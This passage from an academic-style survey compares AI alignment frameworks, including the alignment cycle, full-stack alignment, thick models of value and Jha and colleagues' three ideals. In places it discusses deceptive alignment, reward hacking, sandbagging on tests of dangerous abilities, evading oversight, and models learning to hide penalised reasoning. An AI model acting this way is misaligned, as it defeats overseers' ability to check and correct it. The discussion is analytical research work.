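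Those specialists would still need to talk to one another. Suppose a regulator sees only that people use the recommender too much, and sets the charge at 4 an hour instead of 2. The operator subtracts this from the faulty proxy, the system maximises $4h - h^2$, and use falls to the ideal two hours. Later the engineers correct the proxy. The system now maximises $2h - h^2$, use drops to one hour, and net social value falls from 4 to 3. The technical improvement makes the outcome worse because the regulator's higher charge had been compensating for the faulty proxy.

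## Programmes built in layers: sociotechnical and full-stack alignment

A shared structure can help people diagnose a failure, but they may still not know what to do about it. Several groups have therefore tried to organise technical, normative and institutional work into one programme. The modest versions coordinate specialists but leave their work otherwise unchanged. Full-stack alignment, the most ambitious, would have AI developers, companies, markets and regulators use the same kind of record of what people value.

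### The alignment cycle

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) describes alignment as a loop. It begins with alignment requirements, which specify what properties people want in a system, in which settings, and how to measure them. In forward alignment, developers train the system to meet these requirements by giving it feedback on its behaviour, as in RLHF, and by trying to make good behaviour carry over to conditions absent from training.

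In backward alignment, developers and others check the result and control its use. The checks, which Ji and colleagues call assurance, include safety tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and inspection of the network's internal workings. Governance adds rules from governments, companies and outside auditors. Lessons from both assurance and governance are used to revise the requirements for the next round of training.

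For the maze agent that learned to seek red objects, a test with blue doors would be part of backward alignment, and the result would change the requirements for the next round of training.

Ji and colleagues set four aims for the whole process, which they abbreviate to RICE:

- Robustness: the system works reliably in varied conditions, including under attack.
- Interpretability: people can understand its reasoning, and it does not conceal that reasoning.
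- Controllability: people can direct it and intervene when they need to.
- Ethicality: it respects the norms and values of society.

Most methods serve more than one aim. In the survey's classification, RLHF mainly promotes controllability and ethicality, with some benefit to robustness. Training on hostile inputs mainly promotes robustness, with some benefit to controllability. Governance promotes all four aims.

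Ji and colleagues prefer this scheme to the distinction between outer and inner alignment, which critics find ambiguous. Learning from feedback roughly covers outer alignment, and coping with changed conditions roughly covers inner alignment. They concede that the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in great detail. It has learned the wrong goal if its raters marked such answers down in training, but it is exploiting the feedback if they rewarded detail because it seemed helpful. The answer looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the training data.

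This scheme unifies the work mostly through a set of requirements passed among the people who train, test and regulate a system. Those people could share very little else.

### What sociotechnical alignment adds

Mark, the social-network operator who was content with a recommender that polarised its users, could run this loop for years without finding a problem. If he writes the requirements, the recommender will pass every round of testing. Ji and colleagues would count the polarisation as a failure of ethicality, and a government could force Mark to account for it in the requirements. But their governance stage consists of rules for developing and using AI, and doesn't cover the goals of Mark's company or of the advertising market that pays it.

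Work on sociotechnical alignment has a broader scope, though writers differ on how broad. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, use the term for the challenge of specifying, modelling and evaluating socially desirable AI behaviour. They want researchers to state the behaviour they are after, the normative concept behind it, the method, and the theory that justifies these choices. They also distinguish three normative concepts that people tend to confuse. Values are broad priorities, such as equality. Norms are expectations in a particular setting, such as disclosing one's sources. Morals are judgements of right and wrong, such as that lying is wrong.

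The differences affect how developers build systems. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to avoid offensive words. If a word offends because it breaks a community's norms, the developer should ask members of that community and expect other communities to answer differently. If it offends because demeaning people is wrong everywhere, disagreement among the people rating the word looks more like error.

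*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include the companies, markets, states and professions in which AI systems operate. Changing Mark's business model would count as alignment work in this sense, whereas in Dönmez and Falenska's sense it might count only as a means of changing the recommender.

Edelman and colleagues themselves worry that sociotechnical alignment could become "an umbrella term that provides little guidance" to developers and policymakers. They have reason to worry, because when Dönmez and Falenska's annotators labelled the goals of 281 papers on the subject, their most common label was "underspecified".

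### From connection to quarterly revenue

Full-stack alignment is meant as a more precise goal. The aim is to align AI systems and institutions, at roughly the same time, with what people value. More than thirty researchers, including Gabriel, put their names to the proposal, and a small non-profit, the Meaning Alignment Institute, coordinates the work.

The stack is the series of systems and institutions between a person and the wider economy. In the main example, a person wants meaningful connection with others. The recommender system registers this as engagement, such as clicks. The company that runs the recommender counts daily active users, advertisers count how often people see their adverts, and markets track quarterly revenue. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, oversight bodies see only takedown requests and compliance reports. The Institute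 finds the same loss when a child's love of learning becomes a test score and a patient's well-being becomes a list of billable procedures.

All of these numbers may be accurate, but a lonely person scrolling at midnight and a person arranging to meet friends can generate the same engagement, and nobody further up the stack can tell the two apart.

Edelman and colleagues give three reasons such failures persist. First, incentives at one level distort values at another, as in the example. Second, collective goals become hard to discover or express. Once politicians put test scores at the centre of education, voters and parents argue about how to raise them, and the goal of producing creative or well-rounded citizens never comes up. Third, societies renegotiate their goals too slowly, because elections and regulation take years or decades while technology changes much faster.

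In an earlier research plan, the Full Stack Alignment Task Force argues that the layers have to change together because misalignment in any one of them puts pressure on the rest. If Mark's company alone stopped chasing engagement, it might lose its advertisers to a rival that had not. This is a demanding claim, because it implies that success in a single layer may not last. The plan runs from basic research through expert consensus and targeted policy to flagship deployments and wide adoption.

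### The case against preferences

Many people have complained that companies optimise the wrong numbers. Full-stack alignment adds the claim that these failures persist partly because the standard ways of representing values are too crude.

Part of the argument comes from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which calls the dominant approach "preferentist". A thoroughgoing preferentist accepts four theses: people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences; any rational agent maximises expected utility; aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. The paper says that most alignment methods assume at least two of these.

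Methods that learn from human choices often use a formula known as Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right).$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility function and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. If two options differ in expected utility by 1, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ does so about 95% of the time.

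The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. People also make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging very small and very large probabilities or reacting to how a question is framed. If a man opens an app every night intending to stay for a minute and stays for two hours, a system using this formula will infer that he strongly prefers to stay.

Engineers cannot easily solve this problem by learning people's mistakes and preferences together. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so a woman who reliably seeks what she wants is indistinguishable from one who reliably seeks what she hates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd hypotheses.

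A single utility scale also works only if people can compare any two options. Someone torn between a career abroad and caring for a parent may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires such a scale and point out that expected utility theory provides no test of which preferences are acceptable.

They would align each system with normative standards that suit its social role, instead of with preferences. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, which may differ from doing whatever its user wants at that moment. The people affected would negotiate the standards for each system. Preferences would still be used for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade everything off on one scale. The paper covers a lot of ground quickly, and they describe it as a research agenda rather than a decisive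 argument for any one thesis.

Edelman and colleagues apply the critique to institutions. A record of preferences mixes values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. If someone puts career before relationships, the record looks the same whether the cause is ambition or fear of what colleagues will think. Economists have tried to correct for this, for example by excluding choices people make under the influence of addiction, but preferences alone don't determine which conditions disqualify a choice.

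Preferences also leave out reasons. One group may value free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another would limit harmful speech to protect dignity and safety. The two groups could debate these reasons and perhaps move closer to agreement, but a preference ranking records only that they disagree. It also would not distinguish a society's rejection of slavery from a change of taste.

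Edelman and colleagues concede that preference models can technically represent much of social life with enough additions, such as preferences about other people's welfare. So their complaint is partly about convenience, although they think some kinds of social reasoning do not fit these models at all. I find their point about choosing questions more telling.

To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about particular conflicts, such as between truth and kindness. Choosing those questions requires some idea of what integrity is, so even researchers who try to measure only preferences rely on a theory of value.

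### The case against plain text

Many developers now write values in ordinary language, in constitutions, specifications and prompts, and rely on a language model to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues call this values-as-text. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts may do some of both. The instruction doesn't rank these options, so the model may choose differently from one case to the next. If the developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model might start refusing all medical questions, which nobody could have predicted from either instruction alone.

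A text description of values can also include things that are not values. When projects ask the public for values, some people contribute slogans such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values", which may express a considered view about safety or children, or may just signal loyalty to a side.

The objection works best against short lists of principles. A longer document can explain what honesty is for and when it should give way, and a capable language model can use that explanation. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism because it includes precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to particular roles. But law is also written in ordinary language, which suggests that text and structured representations differ only in degree. A useful experiment would give one model a well-reasoned document and another a structured representation of the same values, then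 compare them on unfamiliar cases.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value as the replacement. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like.

A thick model has to resist distortion, so that a company could not mistake compulsive scrolling for connection, and people could tell a considered change of values from drift under pressure. It should also represent shared norms, social roles and public goods such as trust. Finally, it should record the reasons for a value, so that people and machines can apply it in situations nobody foresaw. That could speed up regulation, since a regulator who knew why a rule existed could extend it without starting again.

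The paper describes four ways to supply the structure, which many theories combine:

- Restrict the subject or format. One might count as values only those criteria for choosing that are part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth" as a mere means.
- Tie values and norms to practice. A rule might count as a norm only if a community accepts it, if it helps people cooperate, or if it came from a legitimate process.
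- Test them for a basic kind of fitness. Honesty might qualify because it remains useful to many people in many situations, and a norm might qualify if people with different interests could justify it to one another.
- Require improvement. A new value might have to correct an omission in an old one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should win. Respect for the person one is talking to might do this for honesty and tact.

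Edelman and colleagues apply the idea in five areas:

| Area | Failure they fear | What a thick model would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants that look after a user's values | An engaging assistant makes vulnerable people dependent on it | A record of the kind of engagement users want on reflection |
| Agents that understand social norms | An AI moderator bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur | Ways to learn a community's norms and judge when enforcing a rule is justifiable |
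| Negotiation between AI agents | Agents escalate a minor trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks | Commitments to values, which would let agents trust one another |
| The economy | AI companions displace human relationships | Measures of flourishing on which payments could depend |
| Democratic regulation | A company's AI obtains permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond | AI representatives that apply constituents' values quickly and give reasons that people can audit |

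An assistant of the first kind might ask a user who mentions "healthy living" what she cares about. If she cares about the joy of physical activity, the assistant would plan for that rather than for better blood tests.

### Whether one representation can serve everyone

The five areas have little in common except their structured representation of values. Edelman and colleagues hope that using it across the stack will keep what a person tells an assistant recognisable when it reaches a market or a regulator.

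The Meaning Alignment Institute describes the information each level would use. Recommenders would use the values that people state, and check whether their actions fit their goals. Companies would use metrics that combine engagement with satisfaction and well-being, and oversight bodies would use reported harms and measures of how well the system preserves values. But these are still metrics, because a regulator responsible for millions of users cannot read everyone's reasons, and somebody has to summarise them. Thick models might improve the summaries, but regulators would still need them.

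The existing examples also represent values in several ways. Moral graph elicitation uses interviews with a language model to record what people pay attention to when they make meaningful choices. Other researchers add norms to mathematical games, so that agents can infer a rule from collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. Others simulate what people would agree to if they bargained. Each could be a good model of value, but translating between them takes further work. Edelman and colleagues describe no case in which one representation has guided a model, a company and a regulator in turn.

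When comparing the three approaches, they acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Elsewhere they write that emerging research shows thick models are viable. That claim is fair for particular tasks but premature for the whole stack.

They also hope that structure will make systems easier to verify, since nobody can prove that a model obeys a vague instruction. A precise statement of a value would give engineers something to prove, but it would not make the proof easier. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a result that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Proofs about restricted systems may still be possible.

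### Whether it would change incentives

Mark may already know that his users want friends more than videos. He maximises engagement because advertisers pay for it, so a richer account of his users' values would show him more exactly what he is neglecting without giving him a reason to change. Similarly, the operator in the recommender calculation had no reason to accept the ideal level of use until somebody charged it for the harm.

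Edelman and colleagues recognise this and propose new economic arrangements. In one, an AI-enabled intermediary bargains on behalf of thousands of consumers. It pays the company behind an AI assistant according to how much the assistant has improved its users' lives, as judged by their own values, instead of paying a subscription. Alternatively, a government could use thick models to identify activity that works against people and tax it more heavily.

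In both cases the money changes the incentive, and people use the thick model to decide what to pay for or tax. That would still be a real contribution, because human flourishing is now largely non-verifiable, so nobody can write a contract that makes payment depend on it. A credible measure would make such contracts possible.

However, a company that earns more when its users report flourishing has a reason to influence their reports and to neglect whatever the measure leaves out, as Holmström and Milgrom's teacher neglected creative problem-solving. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation as an open question. They also ask two questions that concern power and money as much as representation: how scattered consumers could get large AI providers to accept such contracts, and who should bear the risk when outcomes take years to appear.

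Institutions also help form the values they are supposed to serve. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) argues that reducing values to individuals, or to a sum of individuals, is inadequate for understanding the social forces that shape them. It recommends examining the institutional and organisational decisions behind alignment. The warning applies to any thick model built from interviews. If a platform has taught someone to want a large audience, she may sincerely tell an interviewer that this is one of her values.

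### Who decides what counts as a value

The choice of a grammar of values can settle moral disputes, even though such a grammar sounds neutral. Suppose a community has long barred women from inheriting land. The rule counts as a norm if the community's acceptance is enough, but probably not if the people bound by it must be able to justify it to one another. Someone has to choose between these tests, and most of the moral disagreement will reappear in that choice.

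Filtering raises the same problem. In moral graph elicitation, some people who wanted a chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion later spoke of helping a girl connect her choice to her faith and conscience. They reached this view on reflection, which counts in its favour. But many believers value the authority of scripture itself, which is different from valuing a personal relationship with faith.

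It may also be hard to apply the word "thick" consistently. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) assigned two annotators to each of 94 papers to judge whether it characterised values thinly or thickly. The annotators agreed 52.8% of the time. This is indirect evidence, because they were judging papers rather than values and their definition came from anthropology. Still, they were co-authors working from a shared written definition, and companies and regulators with money at stake would probably find it harder to agree.

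Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them, which further complicates the use of interviews. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. Edelman and colleagues criticise text-based methods for treating a model's own suggestions as the user's values. Having a language model interview people about what they really care about could lead to the same mistake.

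### Responses from 2026

Responses so far have been mostly indirect. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) adopts full-stack alignment and thick models as foundations for regulation that would translate public values into enforceable duties such as impact assessments. Wa Nkongolo finds that governments start from very different priorities. The European Union, for example, emphasises fundamental rights, while China emphasises social stability and state security. Wa Nkongolo concludes that technical fixes alone cannot resolve conflicts between values such as privacy and equity. A shared format might show two regulators exactly where they disagree without resolving the disagreement.

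In a different programme, Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and argue that AI systems influence how these develop. They treat alignment as controlling that influence over time, so that people's values develop without manipulation and in ways they would endorse on reflection. Full-stack alignment has a similar aim, since it requires separating considered change from drift. The two programmes differ in emphasis, which matters for design because an accurate record of someone's current values does not establish how much an assistant may do to change them.

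Großmann is more sceptical of the whole enterprise. He agrees that aligned systems can combine into a harmful collective, but he thinks that aligning the collective only moves the problem, because the collective then interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives. Full-stack alignment partly answers this, since it includes the institutions. His objection to a moving target is harder to answer. If deployment changes people's values, a company could defend its product by appealing to values that the product helped to create. He would judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, whereas full-stack alignment needs its target to stay open to revision. The two might be compatible if every revision left a dated record and someone other than the company approved it.

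Großmann also considers the proposal to align AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. Thick models also require someone to decide first what may enter the process as a value.

Reis and La Cava (2026) attempt a narrower unification, of methods rather than targets, which they call integrated alignment. They would combine behavioural methods, which work on what a system does, with representational ones, which work on the information inside it. For the maze agent, that could mean combining the blue-door test with an inspection of the network. Developers could do this without first agreeing on a theory of value, and it would not change Mark's company.

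## Arguments for keeping the problems apart

Jha and colleagues argue that people sometimes cannot work towards different kinds of alignment together, because making a system more aligned in one sense can make it less aligned in another. They are disputing an assumption behind full-stack alignment and all the less ambitious frameworks related to it.

### Three ideals

Alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word should be able to say what they want to align and what target it should match. Researchers usually notice when they disagree about the target. Jha and colleagues think researchers also disagree, often without noticing, about what they want to align. Jha and colleagues describe three ideals that differ on both points.

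Under *task reliability*, a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. It is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short in any respect of the most competent output possible. Following instructions, describing pictures accurately and inventing fewer facts therefore all count as progress. This ideal includes the fine-tuning sense of "alignment" that spread after InstructGPT.

Under *social judiciousness*, a system is misaligned if its output, in the settings where people use it, creates, perpetuates or worsens undesirable trends in society. Alignment here covers the model together with its users and institutions. Jha and colleagues argue that failure can come from biased, unrepresentative or unreliable training data, or from powerful people using the system for bad ends.

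Under *takeover avoidance*, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is that future systems will be more capable than people and will have reason to hide their objectives until nobody can interfere.

| Ideal | What has to match | What it has to match | Where the feared harm comes from | Properties in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | No particular threat | Wanted |
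| Social judiciousness | Systems in real use | An outside moral or social standard | Competence or incompetence | Unwanted |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very advanced system optimises for | Any target that does not lead to takeover | Competence | Unwanted |

These ideals do not correspond one to one with objective, preference and value alignment. Preference alignment, as OpenAI practised it, belongs under task reliability, and value alignment is closest to social judiciousness. Objective alignment falls under both task reliability and takeover avoidance. The CoastRunners boat failed at its task, but a deceptively aligned system might perform every assigned task reliably and still fail at takeover avoidance.

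### How the ideals conflict

The main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented facts as true. Reducing it would give users more accurate answers and limit the misinformation they spread, which is progress on both task reliability and social judiciousness. But a model that represents the world more accurately may also represent its own situation more accurately, including whether it is being tested. If it has goals that its developers would reject, it could use that information to evade their oversight or to deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Someone who worries about takeover might therefore oppose the improvement unless it came with specific countermeasures.

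One fear is that a system will do a task badly, and a different fear is that it will competently pursue the wrong goal. Greater ability makes the first failure less likely, but it also makes a system with bad goals more dangerous.

The same tension can arise within social judiciousness. Jha and colleagues mention racially biased facial recognition software from IBM, which the company tested with the New York police. More diverse training data might make such software more accurate for darker-skinned people, but critics who object to the policing itself would be unlikely to welcome software that helps the police do it better.

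The other source of conflict is the difference between wanted and unwanted properties. In practice, people check different things for each, even though the two are logically equivalent, since a system that does only what people want does nothing they don't want. A developer can test whether a model solves a set of maths problems, but nobody can list everything it should not do, so a model can improve on the tests and get worse in other ways. For example, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people.

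A more worrying case arises when developers penalise objectionable reasoning in the text a model writes before it answers. The model may learn to leave that reasoning out while continuing the behaviour they wanted to stop, so their test would show progress even though the danger had grown.

This second source of conflict is the measurement problem from Wang and Huang's model, in which effort moves from the qualities an evaluation leaves out to those it rewards. The problem is real, but a theory that covers all three ideals explains it, which counts against the claim that nothing unifies them.

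### Whether a conflict rules out a single ideal

Jha and colleagues conclude that if any intervention helps one ideal and harms another, no single ideal can unify the two. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once, rather than to "red" and "square", which differ but can describe the same thing.

The hallucination example shows only that one way of improving accuracy might make a system more dangerous if it already had dangerous goals. A system can still be accurate and have no such goals. Aeroplane designers often deal with similar conflicts. Thicker metal makes a wing stronger but also heavier, yet a better material can make it both stronger and lighter, so the conflict does not mean that there is no such thing as a good wing.

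Some criteria really are impossible to satisfy together and still seem to belong to one concept. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, give fairness as an example. Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to flag borrowers who will default. For any group of borrowers,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group who default, PPV is the share of flagged borrowers who default, FNR is the share of defaulters the algorithm misses, and FPR is the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags. If half of one group defaults and a fifth of another, an algorithm with a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% for both groups wrongly flags 20% of the reliable borrowers in the first and 5% in the second. The algorithm cannot equalise all three measures across groups unless it predicts perfectly or the groups default at the same rate.

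Each measure is still a reasonable test of fairness. Dai and Xiao also cite Bell and colleagues, who studied 18 real datasets and found many models that nearly satisfied the conflicting measures when small differences between groups were allowed.

Dai and Xiao describe similar conflicts between measures of different things, such as accuracy and privacy, so a conflict between two measures does not show whether they belong to one concept or two. A sceptic could answer that fairness is several concepts with one name. Even so, an auditor can collect one set of data and weigh the measures against each other, which is much of what a unified alignment programme would do.

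People who share an ideal can also disagree about an intervention. For example, two developers might both want the least expected harm. A new training method would prevent 10 units of harm from misinformation but, if the model has hidden goals, would raise the chance of a disaster causing 10,000 units of harm by one percentage point. A developer who puts the probability of hidden goals at 1% expects the added risk to cause 1 unit of harm and adopts the method, while one who puts it at 50% expects 50 units and refuses.

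Jha and colleagues come close to this point when they observe that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give the risk low priority must think it implausible. They use this observation to show that disputes about alignment are partly about facts, but it also suggests that one ideal could accommodate both sides.

The comparison with aeroplanes has limits. Aircraft designers agree on what a wing is for and can measure its strength and weight. Alignment researchers have no agreed rate at which to trade fewer false answers for a greater risk of takeover, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would deny that all such goods can be measured on one scale. So the argument counts against any single score for how "aligned" a system is, but not against a single programme, because somebody still has to make the trade-off, and a person who sees only the hallucination rate is badly placed to make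 it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, treat a comparable conflict more cautiously. An AI system better than people at every intellectual task might seize power if it did not pursue its designers' goals, but if it did pursue them, its controllers would have more power than anyone can be trusted with. A would-be dictator needs a system that reliably obeys. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they think other techniques need not. They treat the trade-off as an empirical question to investigate in each context, not a dilemma that follows from the concepts. They recommend robustness, methods for controlling systems that might be misaligned, and especially good governance.

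### Narrow and broad definitions

Christiano argued for treating intent alignment separately because he thought the other problems were less urgent and likely to need different techniques. His argument did not depend on a conflict between the problems. He compared an intent-aligned system to a human assistant who is trying their hardest but might even build an unaligned AI by mistake. Teaching the assistant more about the world would make them better at the job but no more aligned.

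Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked that this separates motivation from competence. A system trying to help will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. The more familiar division, between defining good behaviour and getting a system to produce it, splits the extinction risk between the two problems.

The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that some urgent problems concern competence. A well-meaning AI could give people power faster than their moral judgement develops, invent irresistible entertainment, or produce persuasive but mistaken moral arguments on request. Shah thought that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until it had done so. Dai answered that helping is much harder than realising that one should. He added that a system cannot tell which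 actions are irreversible in the relevant sense without already knowing a good deal about what people value.

Christiano then conceded that it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities, and that he should not have offered the remark about urgency and techniques as a reason. He still thought the problems were conceptually different, and he wanted to discuss them separately and compare their importance. This narrower position is easier to defend, and it leaves open whether one programme should include them all.

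Rob Bensinger of MIRI defends the broad sense of "alignment". He uses "alignment research" to mean AI research aimed at making it possible to do ambitious things safely with sufficiently capable systems. This includes making a system too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators, even though its goals stay the same. It does not usually include isolating the computer the system runs on, which changes the system's surroundings rather than the system itself. He wants researchers to concentrate on the outcomes they care about and fears a precise technical concept would be a poor substitute. He points out that two countries can be aligned because of their circumstances, without caring much about each other.

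Christiano objects that the broadest definition of alignment, which covers whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, would count almost everyone in the field as working on it. That would include people who make systems more capable, if greater capability improves the outcome. Bensinger no longer expects uniform usage and suggests saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" where the difference matters. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a forum post, proposes replacing the word with "aimability", for getting a system to do what its owner intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", for choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes. These terms match the technical and normative parts of Gabriel's division, which also has no separate place for institutions.

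### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, turn the complaint about breadth into a formal argument. They imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that keeps learning after its release, with a reward function that penalises accidents, jerky motion and driving below the legal speed. One day all the cars stop and the passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive empty along the highway at exactly the legal speed. They score almost perfectly because the designers forgot to reward them for carrying people.

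Suppose that self-driving cars carry passengers superbly, but professional drivers lose their jobs and social unrest follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that the usual idea of misalignment covers this case too. In their formal version, a verifier $R_a$ assigns 1 to a course of events that accords with human interests and 0 to one that does not. A reward function is aligned if every policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of leading to a course of events scored 1. Unrest scores 0, so the cars' reward function may fail this test. The combustion engine would fail a similar test because of climate change. They argue that a definition under which all technology is unsafe is no use for AI.

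They therefore distinguish two kinds of misalignment. In *strategic* misalignment, the learner changes the world while it optimises its reward, as the empty cars do. In *agnostic* misalignment, the learner does not change the world during training, and the harm comes later from the system's use. They set aside agnostic misalignment and malicious use as dangers common to all technology.

Under one definition, a learner is non-strategic if it trains in a separate environment, such as a simulator, and its final policy behaves acceptably there. Any learner trained on a fixed dataset provably meets this definition, because nothing it does can change the examples.

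For reinforcement learning in a simulator, a person can check a policy by watching sample runs. If the policy misbehaves in more than a fraction $\delta$ of runs, the chance that $m$ independent runs all look fine is at most $e^{-\delta m}$. Keeping that chance below $\nu$ takes $\ln(1/\nu)/\delta$ runs. About 300 runs are enough to catch, with 95% probability, a policy that fails 1% of the time. Catching one that fails once in a million runs would take about 3 million.

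All this assumes that the person can recognise a bad run. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy, learns that people are happier when they are less intelligent, and slowly makes them less intelligent. An observer might notice only cheerful conversations. The researchers regard all real-world reinforcement learning as unsafe until further research solves the problem.

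The distinction is useful for Mark's recommender, which polarises its users. The polarisation is agnostic if the system learned only from old viewing records, and strategic if it experiments on live users and discovers that anger keeps them watching. Users suffer either way, but banning experiments on live users would help only in the strategic case.

The maze agent is a harder case. If every door in its simulator was red, a person could watch any number of runs and approve them all. The agent would then count as non-strategic, and its later pursuit of red objects would count as an ordinary technological accident, which leaves no place for inner alignment in the classification. The proof about fixed datasets has a similar weakness, because its verifier checks only the examples and not what the system does with them. A chatbot trained on a fixed collection of text would pass whatever its answers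 were.

### What the general word hides

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier. Such a term attracts wide support because it has no fixed meaning and each group can supply its own. Almost anyone can favour AI that is aligned with human values, but that agreement is harder to sustain when somebody has to collect training data and must decide which values to include.

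A developer collecting human ratings has to decide whether to ask about something broad, such as which answer is better, or something specific, such as honesty. They also have to decide whether to define that quality or let the raters interpret it. OpenAI asked raters which summary was best but gave them detailed guidance on what makes a summary good. Google had raters judge a chatbot's safety by objectives derived from the company's own principles. Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness but mostly let its crowdworkers interpret them. Some researchers simply asked raters how well a text aligned with human values.

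If the developer has prescribed a definition, disagreement between raters is noise, but otherwise it may be what the developer wanted to learn about. Kirk and colleagues found one paper that called the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discussed averaging away disagreement as noise. Leaving the definition open doesn't make the result democratic if the raters are a few crowdworkers in the United States.

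This criticism applies more to vague uses of "alignment" than to unification itself. Full-stack alignment is an attempt to specify the values involved and explain why people hold them, so it is less vague than most uses of the term.

Grietzer (2024), in an essay that drew on Jha's earlier ideas, lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem":

1. avoiding takeover by AI agents
2. making AI reasoning intelligible to people
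3. making systems good at solving problems as specified
4. ensuring that AI enhances human agency and does not erode it
5. getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function
6. ensuring that AI leads to desirable systemic and long-term outcomes

Anyone who treats one of these problems as central needs a theory of how the others depend on it, and people who use the general word "alignment" can rely on such a theory without stating it. Grietzer's example is the "Berkeley Model", named after a research group at the University of California. It divides advanced agents into those that have a human utility function and those that will try to take over, so solving the other problems depends on learning the right function.

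Grietzer doubts that complete knowledge of someone's values is necessary or sufficient for helping them safely. People are good to their friends without fully knowing what their friends care about, and a deceptive system could understand human values without acting on them. A system in use also combines a language model with fine-tuning, prompts, plugins, an interface and the habits of its users, so it may not have a single layer of values for anyone to correct.

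Grietzer also resists adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one, because doing so would suggest that good institutions get people to carry out a utility function chosen in advance. Full-stack alignment avoids much of this objection by rejecting utility functions and leaving values open to revision. Grietzer could still say that technical work and institutional reform are complementary but different kinds of task.

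A general term can also make a wrong sound less serious. Someone may lose a job or a loan because of biased software. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) consider it a euphemism to call this mere "misalignment".

Großmann worries about judgements made in hindsight. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, people might reasonably have considered the act aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, the same act would count as misaligned under a definition based on consequences. Unless people specify the relevant intention beforehand, they can describe almost any harm as unintended and use "misalignment" to explain every failure.

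### Failures and their remedies

An investigator who knows only that a system is misaligned doesn't know what to repair. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates specification problems from generalisation problems because their technical solutions tend to look very different. The table extends this idea to other failures.

| Failure | Cause | Remedy | What "misaligned" leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
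| Reward hacking, as in CoastRunners | The score omits something people want | Correct the score | The system did what the score rewarded |
| Wrongly learned goal, as in the maze | Every training case fits two goals | Add cases that separate the goals, or inspect the network | The score was already right |
| Deceptive alignment | Good behaviour in training serves some other end | Inspect the network and limit what the system can do | Passing a test is weak evidence of safety |
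| Error, such as misstating a refund policy | The system lacks knowledge or skill | Better information and training | There may be no bad goal, and the remedy adds capability |
| Biased decisions about jobs or loans | The data is unrepresentative or records past injustice | Better data, compensation, or a decision not to use the system | Somebody suffered a wrong and somebody is responsible |
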